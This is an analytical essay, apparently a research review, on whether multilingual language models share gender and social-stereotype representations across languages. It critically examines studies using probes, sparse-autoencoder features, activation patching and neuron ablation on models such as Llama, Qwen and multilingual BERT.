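If French writers hold the same stereotype as English ones, a is also 1.5, and s is 1.5 for any value of t, whether none of the text comes from English or nearly all of it does. If the stereotypes differ, one measurement of s still can't determine both a and t. A position of 0.85 could come from French text with a mild stereotype and no English influence, or from an equal mixture of English-derived text at 1.5 and local text at 0.2. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure a separately or change t by editing the training text.

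EuroGEST also makes agreement between languages somewhat easier to find. All its items come from English, so a stereotype that only Bulgarians hold would never appear. Rowe and colleagues chose European languages partly because the societies that speak them are comparable.

### Where the stereotypes diverge

Disagreements between languages are more useful, particularly when several models show the same one. In Czech, the stereotype that men are childish leaned feminine in EuroLLM, Salamandra and Teuken, three models from different developers. In Slovenian, weakness was clearly feminine in all three, although it was neutral or even masculine in most other languages. The common cause is probably something in Czech and Slovenian text, unless machine translation introduced systematic errors into those sentences.

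*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measures such differences for English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Language accounts for 6.1% of the variance in stereotype scores and the model for 4.4%. The combination of language and type of bias accounts for another 6.2%, but the combination of model and type of bias accounts for only 2.0%, which isn't statistically significant. Which kinds of stereotype are strong thus depends more on the language than on the model, as one would expect if the text determines the positions. The analysis leaves most of the variance (64.6%) unexplained.

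*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same thing. The study had 11 models rate the urgency of emergency calls, in English and Mandarin, that differed only in a detail about the people involved. Changing a person's gender affected the ratings more in Mandarin, while describing a suspect as a Black man affected them more in English. That fits the first version, since race and policing are a far more common subject in American text than in Chinese text. But the study used only five scenarios for each attribute.

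Comparisons between languages can miss differences within a language. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six models on Reddit posts and found that their choices between men and women were more one-sided for posts from Australian communities than for posts from Canadian ones. The scores don't show whether the choices followed the stereotype, and the posts covered different topics. Even so, English text may not contain a single set of stereotypes that could carry over into other languages.

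Language appears to affect the type of stereotype more than its strength. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models that they had just hired a candidate, gave them only the candidate's sex, and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire about that person. The table shows how much more emotional the models rated women than men, in standard deviations. The human column gives the gap between women's and men's self-ratings in the United States, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea.

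| Prompt language | Human gap | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek | Syn-Pro | HyperCLOVA X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.65 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.47 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Korean | 0.41 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

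If each language's text reflected its speakers' views and the models reproduced them, the figures would fall down each column. Gemini's fall only slightly, while Claude's rise, and Claude's gap in Korean is five times the Korean human gap. Every figure for the three American models is higher than every figure for the three Asian ones. Claude and HyperCLOVA X were both trained on Korean text, but their gaps in Korean are 2.04 and 0.16, so Korean text can't determine the size of the gap.

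Training after pretraining may account for much of this, since it can suppress stereotypes in some languages but not in others. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human figures are self-descriptions measured relative to the spread among people, while the models' figures are measured relative to the spread among 400 runs of one model.

The questionnaire items with the largest gaps also differed between languages. Choi and colleagues ranked the 16 emotionality items by gap size in each language and found an average rank correlation of 0.436 between languages. For Claude, the correlation was 0.827 between English and Japanese but only 0.255 between English and Korean. With 16 items, these correlations are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the model translates a single set of stereotypes into each language.

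Agreement between languages also depends on the model. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the adjectives for boys and girls in some 350,000 children's stories that three models wrote in eight languages. In every language, the two larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used more words for warmth and concern for others to describe girls than boys. Across all the types of trait measured, however, Qwen's pattern of bias was similar in most pairs of languages, while Llama's pattern in English had little or negative similarity to its patterns in several other languages.

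Qwen and Llama learned from large multilingual collections that probably overlap a good deal. If the text alone determined how closely stereotypes agree across languages, the two models should have been more alike. Their training mixtures and later tuning differ, which may be enough to explain the difference. Or Qwen may merge its languages more than Llama does, so that each language's associations affect the others more. Comparing the two models' gender axes would help test this, but no one appears to have done so.

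## Fourth explanation: the overlap comes from grammar, names or the method of measurement

Shared concepts, parameter reuse and similar text could each lead a model to represent social gender in the same way across languages, but its "gender" directions could also overlap without any shared representation or stereotypes. Grammar could cause the overlap because some languages, such as French and Spanish, put tables and bridges into the same two noun classes as women and men. Names could cause it because biographies in most European languages contain names such as Maria. The method of measurement could also be responsible, since vectors with hundreds of dimensions can point the same way for reasons unrelated to meaning.

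### Tables, bridges and people

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) and "mujer" (woman) are both feminine, so both take "la" and feminine adjectives. The classes follow sex only loosely. As Schröter and Basirat point out, German "das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter, and the sun is masculine in French but feminine in German.

An example with invented numbers shows how grammar could distort a gender axis. The first number in each vector encodes the gender of people, and the second encodes grammatical gender. In Spanish, "mujer" (woman) is (2, 1) and "hombre" (man) is (−2, −1), because the words differ in both respects. The axis between them, scaled to length 1, is g = (0.89, 0.45). "Mesa" (table) is (0, 1), because it is grammatically feminine but not associated with women or men. Its position on the axis is 0.45, so its grammatical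 gender alone makes it look mildly female.

If French works the same way, its axis coincides with the Spanish one, while an English axis of (1, 0) has a cosine of only 0.89 with both. Grammar should therefore make French and Spanish more similar to each other than to English. The biography probes of Gonen and colleagues show no sign of this. The English probe worked as well as the French probe on Spanish text, and slightly better than the Spanish probe on French text. The English probe had several times more training data, which may hide a small effect of grammar, but a large effect should have been visible.

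### A shared feature for grammatical gender

Models share representations of grammatical gender across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They took sentences in those languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of text with every word annotated for grammar. For each language and concept, such as gender or tense, they trained a probe on the sum of a sentence's token vectors in the middle layer. They then split the vectors into sparse features and listed the 32 that most influenced each probe.

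For some concepts, the lists for different languages overlapped by as much as half. Overlap is again the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 32 overlap by half when they share about 21 features. Two random lists would share almost none, since each autoencoder has about 33,000 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for grammatical gender.

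The team also set every feature on at least two languages' lists to zero. This reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which the team describes as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of features accounts for most of the drop. Both figures are averages over all the grammatical concepts, so they don't isolate the effect on gender. They also come from the original probes, and a new probe might find gender information that the old ones did not use.

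Some of the sharing might have nothing to do with gender. Long sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain a feminine word, so a feature that tracks length could help a gender probe in any language. But it would help probes for other concepts just as much, and the shared features for two different concepts overlap by only 13.9% on average. The features for masculine and singular overlap much more, at 40.6%, probably because words such as French "il" express both. Part of what looks like a shared masculine feature may therefore be a feature for singular words.

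Even so, this is strong evidence that many languages share a masculine–feminine axis for grammar. A translation experiment suggests that the axis also affects words for people. Brinkmann and colleagues chose one shared feature per concept and set it to an artificial value while Llama translated. Their gender sentences were about named people, such as "When Sarah was at the park", which continues with "she". Changing the feature often switched the output, for instance from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one. However, they chose the features by hand and sometimes had to set values far higher than any that occur naturally.

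The experiment doesn't show where occupations fall on the axis. Sarah's name already indicates her gender, and the gender examples include no nurse or engineer whose gender is unstated. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that sharing could cause bias if two languages attach different connotations to the same grammatical category, but they didn't test this.

### Separating grammar from the gender of people

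Xiao and Li tried to remove grammatical gender without removing the gender of people. They put about 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French into ten neutral template sentences. They took the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors as the direction of grammatical gender and projected it out. They then measured how much this reduced the gap between held-out masculine and feminine nouns, and how much of the gap between 100 pairs of job titles, such as "actor" and "actriz", remained. The paper defines these gaps in two ways. One definition measures both gaps along the direction just removed, where they would be zero, so the results must refer to the other, which uses a separate direction for social gender.

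| Language | Model | Reduction in noun gap | Job-title gap remaining | Implied cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | BETO (Spanish only) | 98.0% | 92.1% | 0.28 |
| Spanish | Multilingual BERT | 97.7% | 78.3% | 0.47 |
| Spanish | XLM-R | 95.7% | 82.9% | 0.41 |
| French | CamemBERT (French only) | 98.9% | 78.4% | 0.46 |
| French | Multilingual BERT | 96.8% | 76.7% | 0.48 |
| French | XLM-R | 98.0% | 75.9% | 0.49 |

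The noun gap is almost guaranteed to shrink, because removing the difference between two means leaves only sampling noise. The job titles are more informative. Suppose the step from "actor" to "actriz" points along the social gender direction, and let c be the cosine between that direction and the grammatical one. The projection then removes a fraction c² of the gap, which gives the last column of the table.

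On this rough estimate, grammatical and social gender overlap but are far from identical, which limits how much grammar can contribute to the overlap between languages. Even if Spanish and French had the same grammatical direction in multilingual BERT, that direction would add only 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.23 to the cosine between their social gender axes. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so grammar can't explain much of the cosine of 0.777 between English and French.

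The true contribution of grammar could be larger, because endings like "-triz" may carry grammatical information that a direction estimated from inanimate nouns misses. The job titles also provide no evidence about stereotypes, since "actriz" is female by definition. Xiao and Li left out titles with the same form for men and women, which would have been the closest equivalents of "nurse".

The way a model represents the gender of people could also shape how it represents grammatical gender. In Schröter and Basirat's experiments, information about masculine and feminine nouns transferred well from Arabic and Italian to most other languages, but transfer involving Danish, whose genders are "common" and "neuter", was poor. We'd expect this if words such as "mother" and "uncle" provide what the languages share, since the experiments used nouns of every kind. However, a probe trained without the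 label "common" can't predict it, so the labels alone explain some of the failure in Danish.

The transferable information was greatest in layers 9 to 11 of 12. Schröter and Basirat take this as a sign that the information concerns meaning more than word form. That is plausible, but by those layers a noun's vector also contains information from its article and adjectives, which mark gender too.

### Whether grammar changes how models describe things

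A well-known psychology experiment reported that German speakers, whose word for "bridge" is feminine, tend to describe bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives, while Spanish speakers, whose word is masculine, choose stereotypically masculine ones. Later studies failed to replicate the result. If language models showed this effect, grammatical gender could create associations that look like social stereotypes.

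In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B in ten languages. They asked the model 50 times to describe each noun, translated the adjectives into English to remove gendered endings, and trained a classifier to predict the noun's gender from the translations. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% in Hindi to 69.0% in Greek. When they trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth, accuracy ranged from 48.8% in Hindi to 62.8% in Portuguese. They conclude that the model is biased similarly in different languages.

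These accuracies are less impressive than they look. In Italian, the classifier was right about 73.0% of masculine nouns, 54.3% of feminine ones and 68.2% overall. This implies that about 74% of the nouns were masculine, so always answering "masculine" would have been more accurate. If we weight both genders equally, the classifier's average accuracy is about 62% within a language and 58% in one it wasn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

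A simpler explanation for the transfer is that all ten languages are Indo-European, and many related nouns have kept the same gender. The word for "door", for example, is feminine in French, Italian and Spanish. If a model describes doors similarly in every language, a classifier can learn from French that the adjectives used for doors go with feminine nouns, and then predict the gender of Italian nouns, even if the model doesn't associate doors with women.

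Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, controlled for a noun's meaning in Wikipedia text in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Let g be a noun's gender, n its meaning and a an adjective. The ordinary distribution of adjectives for feminine nouns averages only over meanings that happen to be feminine:

p(a | g) = Σ_n p(a | g, n) p(n | g)

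To isolate the effect of gender, they instead averaged over all the nouns, as if each could have either gender:

p(a | do(g)) = Σ_n p(a | g, n) p(n)

Before this correction, knowing the gender reduced uncertainty about the adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits, depending on the language. After it, the reduction was less than 0.001 bits in every language. A further control used models trained on shuffled gender labels. The difference between the results with real and shuffled labels was statistically significant but tiny.

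The study covers human text about common inanimate nouns, so it doesn't rule out an effect in language models or on words for people. But it makes the noun's meaning a much better explanation of the adjective results than its gender. I think those results provide very little evidence of a shared bias.

Grammar does seem to matter when the noun refers to a person. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that a word's grammatical gender changed how often image generators depicted men or women, even among words from the same semantic category. The effect didn't always match the grammatical gender, though. With DALL-E 3, feminine wording in Russian and German produced fewer women than the English prompts did.

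### Names and pronouns

In the biographies used to study multilingual BERT, the gender labels come from names and pronouns that are also part of the text each vector represents. A probe can therefore recover the label from those words without relying on a stereotype. For example, "Maria Lopez is an engineer. She lives in Leeds" is easy to classify as female from "Maria" and "She", even though engineers are stereotypically male.

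Names could also explain why the probes transfer. Maria, Daniel and David look the same in English, French and Spanish, so a probe that learned to recognise gendered names in English would work on French biographies even if the model had no concept of gender shared across languages.

Names and pronouns explain the accuracies better than grammar does. Spanish marks gender on articles, adjectives and many job titles, so if grammar were the main clue, the probes should do best in Spanish. They do worst in Spanish, even when trained on it. Spanish speakers usually omit the subject pronoun, and "su" means both "his" and "her", so a short biography may contain few gendered pronouns or none. The labelling script also has fewer pronouns to use in Spanish, so noisier labels could also lower the accuracy.

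Researchers could test this explanation by removing names and pronouns before training the probe. In French, this would still leave gendered words such as "née" (born) and "infirmière" (female nurse), so they would also need to reduce words to a form that doesn't mark gender. No one appears to have repeated the comparison across languages with these changes.

A probe can succeed even if the model has no stereotype. Suppose the vectors encode only a person's occupation, and most nurses in the biographies are women. The probe will then learn from the labels that nurses are usually female, although that association was never in the model. To avoid this, researchers can fit the gender axis on texts that state a person's gender, then measure where a neutral sentence such as "the nurse came in" falls on it.

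### Language means, uneven variance and translated lists

When researchers pool several languages to find a gender direction, the result can include differences between the languages' average vectors. Women are the subjects of 46.3% of the English biographies but only 28.5% of the French ones. If we pool equal numbers from each language, 61.9% of the women's biographies are in English, but only 42.9% of the men's. The difference between the average female and male vectors then includes 0.19 times the difference between the English and French averages. As a result, a probe can predict "female" more often for English text, and the direction will look shared because it was computed from both languages.

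Subtracting each language's mean removes this component. It is best to balance the genders in each sample first, since the mean of a mostly male sample leans towards the male side. Gonen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so pooling can't explain their results.

Uneven variance is harder to rule out. Suppose one of the 768 dimensions has as much variance as the other 767 combined. If we assign "male" and "female" labels at random in two languages and take the difference between the group means in each, both differences will tend to lie along that dimension, and their cosine will typically be about 0.34 in absolute value.

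Comparison with a random subspace doesn't catch this, because a random direction is unlikely to lie near the dominant dimension. It only controls for the number of directions. A better control is to shuffle the labels in each language many times, fit directions to them, and see how often the cosine is as high as the real one. Researchers can also rescale the vectors so that all dimensions vary equally.

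In multilingual BERT, uneven variance probably doesn't explain the high cosine of 0.777 between English and French. The average cosine over all pairings of gender directions was close to chance, so a dominant dimension is unlikely to be affecting every classifier. Although 0.777 is the highest of 10,000 values, the highest of that many random cosines would be only about 0.14.

Translated word lists can make two languages look more alike than they are. If we translate English pairs such as "father" and "mother" into French and fit one direction to each language's list, both directions will include whatever else separates fathers from mothers, such as an association with childcare. Using text that people wrote independently in each language, such as the biographies, controls for this.

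### Languages and attributes without grammatical gender

If grammar caused the overlap, the overlap should disappear in languages without grammatical gender. The best evidence that it persists comes from the experiment in which using a direction from English family words slightly reduced the gap between "he" and "she" in Chinese. Chinese nouns have no gender, and the experiment used neither names nor translated word lists to find the direction. The effect was small and the experiment had no random control, so it only modestly supports a shared axis.

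Other studies measure bias in the models' output. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested four models in Persian, which has neither gendered nouns nor separate words for "he" and "she". All four showed gender stereotypes about academic subjects, professions, colours and sports, and the disparities were consistently larger than in English. So a model can clearly have strong stereotypes in a language without grammatical gender, but measuring output can't show that languages share an axis.

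*Bias Beyond English* (2025), by contrast, finds no clear pattern of gender bias in Thai and Indonesian but a stronger bias in Russian, where gender marking is widespread, and suggests that grammar reinforces bias. But Thai "khao" and Indonesian "dia" can both mean "he" or "she", which can make a test less able to detect bias. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* describes the same problem in Finnish, where "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence because "hän" covers both pronouns. Comparing two identical sentences will show no bias, whatever the model has learned. In languages with a lot of gender marking, changing a person's gender can alter most of the sentence, so the score can reflect many differences besides gender.

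The effect of grammar also depends on the model. In the children's stories that Ouyang and colleagues collected, Llama-3.1-8B's adjectives for boys and girls differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen-3-8B's adjectives differed by about the same amount in both groups of languages. If grammar alone caused the gap between the groups, both models should have shown it.

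Attributes such as age and social class are a cleaner test, because grammar doesn't mark them in any of these languages. The probes of Tumurchuluun and colleagues covered both, and one of their four languages, Turkish, has no grammatical gender. The best layers scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5. Scores varied more between categories than between languages, and socioeconomic status was the easiest to detect, which grammatical gender can't explain.

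It is less clear that the probes detected stereotypes. They separated correct answers from stereotyped ones, but the stereotyped answers all contradicted the passage, so a probe could succeed by detecting that an answer is wrong. In one item, for example, a grandson struggles with an app, and the stereotyped answer names the grandfather. The English-centred model OLMo-7B scored 0.757 in English but 0.556 on average in the other languages, as we'd expect if the probes depend on how well a model understands the passage.

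Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.494 and 0.498, so the original probes detected a real difference between the two kinds of answer. The shuffled-label test can't distinguish whether that difference is stereotype or correctness. Researchers could separate the two by adding questions whose correct answer fits the stereotype. A probe for stereotypes should group "the grandfather" with the stereotyped answers even when it is correct.

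## Whether shared components cause biased answers in every language

A model could represent gender or age along the same axis in several languages without that axis affecting its answers. Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing for causal transfer, in which changing one component has the same effect on biased answers in several languages. Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed sparse features one at a time. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) switched off hundreds of neurons at once.

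### Reading information and changing answers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that high probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured this mismatch in six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. After only 1,000 steps, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, pushing the vectors along the probe's direction affected the answers no more than pushing them along a random direction. Xun edited one layer at a time, so stronger interventions might have changed the answers.

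Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Copying certain middle-layer vectors from one image to another changed the model's count, even though probes could read little about the count from those vectors.

### Where stereotypes affect the answer

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared readability with influence in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their probes separated correct answers from stereotyped ones best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama, and at layers 21 to 23 in Qwen (36 layers) and Gemma (42 layers).

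To find where the model's answer is decided, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. They ran each question with the sentence that settles it (the clean run) and without that sentence (the corrupted run). They then estimated how much the corrupted run's answer would change if they copied in the clean run's vector at layer ℓ:

influence(ℓ) ≈ ∇m · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

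Here m is the correct option's score minus the score of the highest-scoring incorrect option, and ∇m gives the rate at which m changes with each coordinate of the vector. The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate between the two vectors, which avoids running the model again for every layer.

Estimated influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. The probes peaked earlier, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

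This method may itself partly produce a final-layer peak. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a late vector contains everything that earlier layers added. Suppose a model has three layers, and each adds 1 to m at the last position in the text. Copying the vector after layer 1 transfers a change of 1, after layer 2 a change of 2, and after layer 3 a change of 3. Influence appears to peak at layer 3, although every layer contributed equally. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this accumulation in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the last position's vector as a full bottleneck for the computation there.

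Copying the vectors at every position would cause a different problem, because an exact copy would reproduce the clean run from that layer onwards. The true influence would then be the same at every layer, and any peak would be an error in the estimate. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found that the estimate is poor for whole vectors but good for smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head. Patching only what each layer adds would therefore give a more reliable estimate.

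Influence became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, several layers before the probes peaked, so the distance between the peaks doesn't mean that the information has no effect for half of the model. The two curves also may not track the same information, because the probes compared a correct answer with a stereotyped one, while the patching described above compared a question with and without evidence.

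### Removing one sparse feature at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues next used four sets of sparse autoencoders to look for individual features to remove. In ambiguous questions, they compared how active each feature was on the stereotyped answer, such as "grandfather", and on the alternative, "grandson". For each social category, they selected the three features that best separated the two answers at each point in the model.

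This could select features for old age itself rather than the stereotype that old people struggle with technology. Questions with the opposite wording, for which "grandson" is the stereotyped answer, should reduce the problem. But of the 139 selected Llama features that had descriptions, 123 matched their category, with themes such as gendered pronouns, kinship and later life. These themes seem more like parts of an attribute axis than stereotypes.

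The team set each feature to zero and measured the change in bias on SHADES in English, Spanish and Dutch. Bias rose in some cases and fell in others. Removing disability features from Llama made answers more stereotyped on average with one set of autoencoders, while removing them from Gemma made answers less stereotyped.

To compare languages, the team calculated a language-specificity score for each feature:

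score = standard deviation of the changes across languages ÷ average size of the change

Between 6% and 18% of features scored below 0.5, the threshold for counting as language-agnostic. No feature scored below 0.5 when the same score was calculated across social categories.

Dividing the standard deviation across languages by the average effect makes weak effects look language-dependent. Suppose removing one feature changes bias by −0.05 in all three languages, and removing another changes it by −0.01 in all three. If measurement errors add 0.01 in one language and subtract 0.01 in another, the standard deviation is 0.008 for both features. The strong feature then scores 0.16 and the weak one 0.82, so only the strong feature counts as language-agnostic, even though each feature's true effect is the same in every language.

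Noise can also produce low scores. Suppose a feature has no effect, and the errors in the three languages are independent, normally distributed and equally large. The score will still fall below 0.5 in 7.4% or 10.6% of cases, depending on which version of the standard deviation one uses. The results for the four sets were:

| Autoencoders | Features active at once | Average change in bias | Significant reductions in bias | Language-agnostic features |
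| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-Scope | 50 | −0.055 | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 | −0.016 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |
| Qwen-Multi | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |

In the three sets other than Llama-Scope, chance could account for all the language-agnostic features and most of the significant reductions. Even if the features did nothing, a two-sided test at the 5% level would find significant reductions in 2.5% of cases.

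Llama-Scope's larger effects may come partly from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. To remove a feature, the team rewrote the model's vector as a sum of features, set one to zero and put the sum of the rest back into the model. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce a vector exactly, so this can change the model's answers even if no feature is removed. Unless the baseline model also ran with the autoencoder, every effect measured at a given layer includes the same error, which could easily affect all three languages alike. The error should be largest for Llama-Scope, which rebuilds each vector from only 50 features. But each of those features carries more information, so removing one should also have a larger effect. Running the model with the autoencoder but without removing anything would show how much of the effect comes from the error.

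The category criterion is much harder to meet by chance, because a feature's effects must agree across about seven types of bias instead of three languages. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of features would meet it by chance, or roughly five of the 2,480 tested. The experiment found some language-agnostic features and no category-agnostic ones, which is therefore close to what one would expect if the features had no effect. The experiment tests causal transfer directly, but it provides little evidence for or against it.

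### Switching off 500 neurons

Gamboa and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the model's output. They used integrated gap gradients, a method that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed in *The Devil is in the Neurons* for English models similar to BERT.

The method uses prompts with a missing word, such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things". Let G(v) be the probability of the stereotyped word, "Women", minus the probability of "Men" when a neuron's activation is v. If the neuron's normal activation is w, its score is

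IG² = w ∫₀¹ G′(αw) dα = G(w) − G(0)

The second step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score is therefore how much the gap would shrink if the neuron were set to zero. If the gap is 0.30 with the neuron and 0.27 without it, the score is 0.03. Gamboa and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps, added up each neuron's scores over prompts from CrowS-Pairs, and kept the 500 neurons with the highest totals.

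They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested three instruction-tuned models on ambiguous BBQ questions in four languages. Overall, bias scores fell by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 22% in Gemma-3-4B and 26% in Olmo-3-7B. The scores before and after were:

| Test language | Llama | Gemma | Olmo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
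| German | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.18 |

Bias fell in all 12 cases, but this doesn't show that the languages share a cause. The team appears to have chosen one set of neurons using prompts in all four languages. If each language had its own separate 125 bias neurons, switching off all 500 would still reduce bias in all four.

A clearer test would select neurons in English and switch them off while the model answers in Chinese. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested something similar for positive and negative sentiment. A direction computed from English words alone successfully steered Gemma-3's Icelandic output 62.3% of the time, and a direction computed from words in several languages did better.

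Some of the fall in bias may be due to general damage to the models. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge tests fell by 10.3 points, from 53.5% to 43.2%, while Gemma's fell by 4.4 points and Olmo's by 1.5. A model that picks answers at random on ambiguous BBQ questions chooses the stereotyped person as often as the other one, so its bias score is zero. Llama's 85% fall in bias is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, and Olmo's smaller fall is more convincing because Olmo lost little accuracy.

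The bias score could also exaggerate the effect, because it covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased at the start. Any edit that changes answers haphazardly will tend to lower such extreme scores.

Switching off randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the fall comes from these problems. Liu and colleagues included this control in English and found that random neurons had very little effect. Gamboa and colleagues instead compared their neurons with others that were unusually active on biased text. Switching off the comparison neurons reduced overall bias by only 1% to 20%, which suggests that the main result isn't entirely due to haphazard changes. But in Llama it lowered the Filipino score by 74% and raised the German one by 43%, so scores for a single language can change a lot for unclear reasons.

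### How many neurons languages share

Gamboa and colleagues also selected the top 500 neurons separately for each language. The overlap between two languages ranged from 6.6% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 30.6% for English and Chinese in Llama. They conclude that the neurons for different languages are "largely distinct".

The overlaps are much larger than chance would produce. Llama has 458,752 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share on average 500/458,752 of their members, or about 0.1%. This is about half a neuron, whereas the English and Chinese sets share 153.

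Since most of the selected neurons are in the last two layers, a stricter comparison would draw both random sets from those layers alone. The two layers contain 28,672 neurons, which gives an expected overlap of 1.7%, or about nine neurons. The English–Chinese overlap is almost 18 times as large. Even Chinese and Filipino, at 12% in Llama, share about seven times as many neurons as expected by chance. In Olmo, the expected overlap is 2.3%, and the lowest observed overlap is about three times that.

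Full sharing is also unlikely to produce a 100% overlap, because the selection of neurons is noisy even within one language. When Liu and colleagues changed only the wording of English prompts, 75% of the selected neurons stayed the same for ethnicity in BERT, but only 36% did for physical appearance in RoBERTa. Comparing the neurons selected from two halves of the English prompts in Llama would show how close 30.6% is to the highest overlap one could expect. For everyday concepts such as "earthquake", Riemenschneider and Frank found that languages shared about a sixth of their best 500 neurons, which is near the middle of the range for bias.

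These shared neurons are the best available evidence for causal transfer. The score estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, so a neuron on both the English and Chinese lists should increase the preference for stereotyped words in both languages. Llama appears to have about 150 such neurons. Each may have a small effect, and the unshared 70% of each list could still matter more.

It is less clear why some pairs of languages share more than others. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that languages with a lot of training text encode bias more similarly, since pairs that include Filipino have low overlaps. But the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the others covered seven categories. Comparing Filipino with English on those two categories alone would remove this difference in coverage.

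The high overlap between English and Chinese counts against explanations based on script or language family. Both languages lack grammatical gender, which could contribute to the overlap for gender bias but could hardly explain the overlap for age, religion or nationality bias.

### Why the studies disagree about social categories

Gamboa and colleagues found much more overlap between social categories than between languages. Pairs of categories shared between 11.4% and 80.8% of their neurons. In Gemma, for example, age and disability shared 43.2%, about twice as much as English and Chinese did. Tumurchuluun and colleagues, by contrast, found no features that acted alike across categories.

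The two results are compatible because the studies used different components and criteria. One neuron can respond to both old age and disability, while a sparse autoencoder would probably split that response into two features. A neuron also counts towards an overlap if it is on at least two lists, whereas a feature is category-agnostic only if its effects are of similar size on all the types of bias tested.

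The design also makes overlap between categories more likely than overlap between languages. Prompts about age and prompts about disability both came from several languages, so neurons that promote words in English or German could appear on both lists. The prompts for different languages had no output language in common.

Some shared neurons may have nothing to do with stereotypes. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports finding neurons in the final layer that adjust how confident a model is, with little effect on which word it ranks first. If "Women" and "Men" are the only possible answers and their scores differ by 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. A neuron that makes the model more confident by doubling both scores would widen the gap to 76 points. Integrated gap gradients would therefore identify it as a bias neuron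 in every category and language. Switching off such neurons could also reduce general accuracy, as happened in Llama.

The length of the lists probably matters too. Liu and colleagues used a strict cut-off that left about 15 neurons for ethnicity in BERT. When they changed the pair of groups or the type of adjective in the prompt, fewer than one of these neurons on average was still selected. A list of 500 could include many general-purpose neurons. Checking whether the listed neurons also widen the gap between words unrelated to social groups, such as "tea" and "coffee", would help identify the general-purpose ones.

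### Late neurons and shared middle layers

In Llama, most of the bias neurons were in layers 31 and 32, the last two. This seems to conflict with the idea that languages share concepts mainly in the middle layers, but where researchers find these neurons depends heavily on how they look for them.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searched the same Llama model for neurons that respond differently to masculine, feminine and neutral English sentences, and found most of them in the first three layers. The sentences contained words such as "he" and "actress", which early layers can detect. By contrast, a method that measures effects on the output tends to find late neurons, which act on word scores almost directly.

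Early and middle neurons can also look less important than they are, because later components may compensate when researchers switch a neuron off. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the original effect.

The late neurons may simply turn an association from the middle layers into words. If the vector that reaches a late neuron already places "nurse" towards the female end of the gender axis, a neuron that responds to that direction will raise the score of "she".

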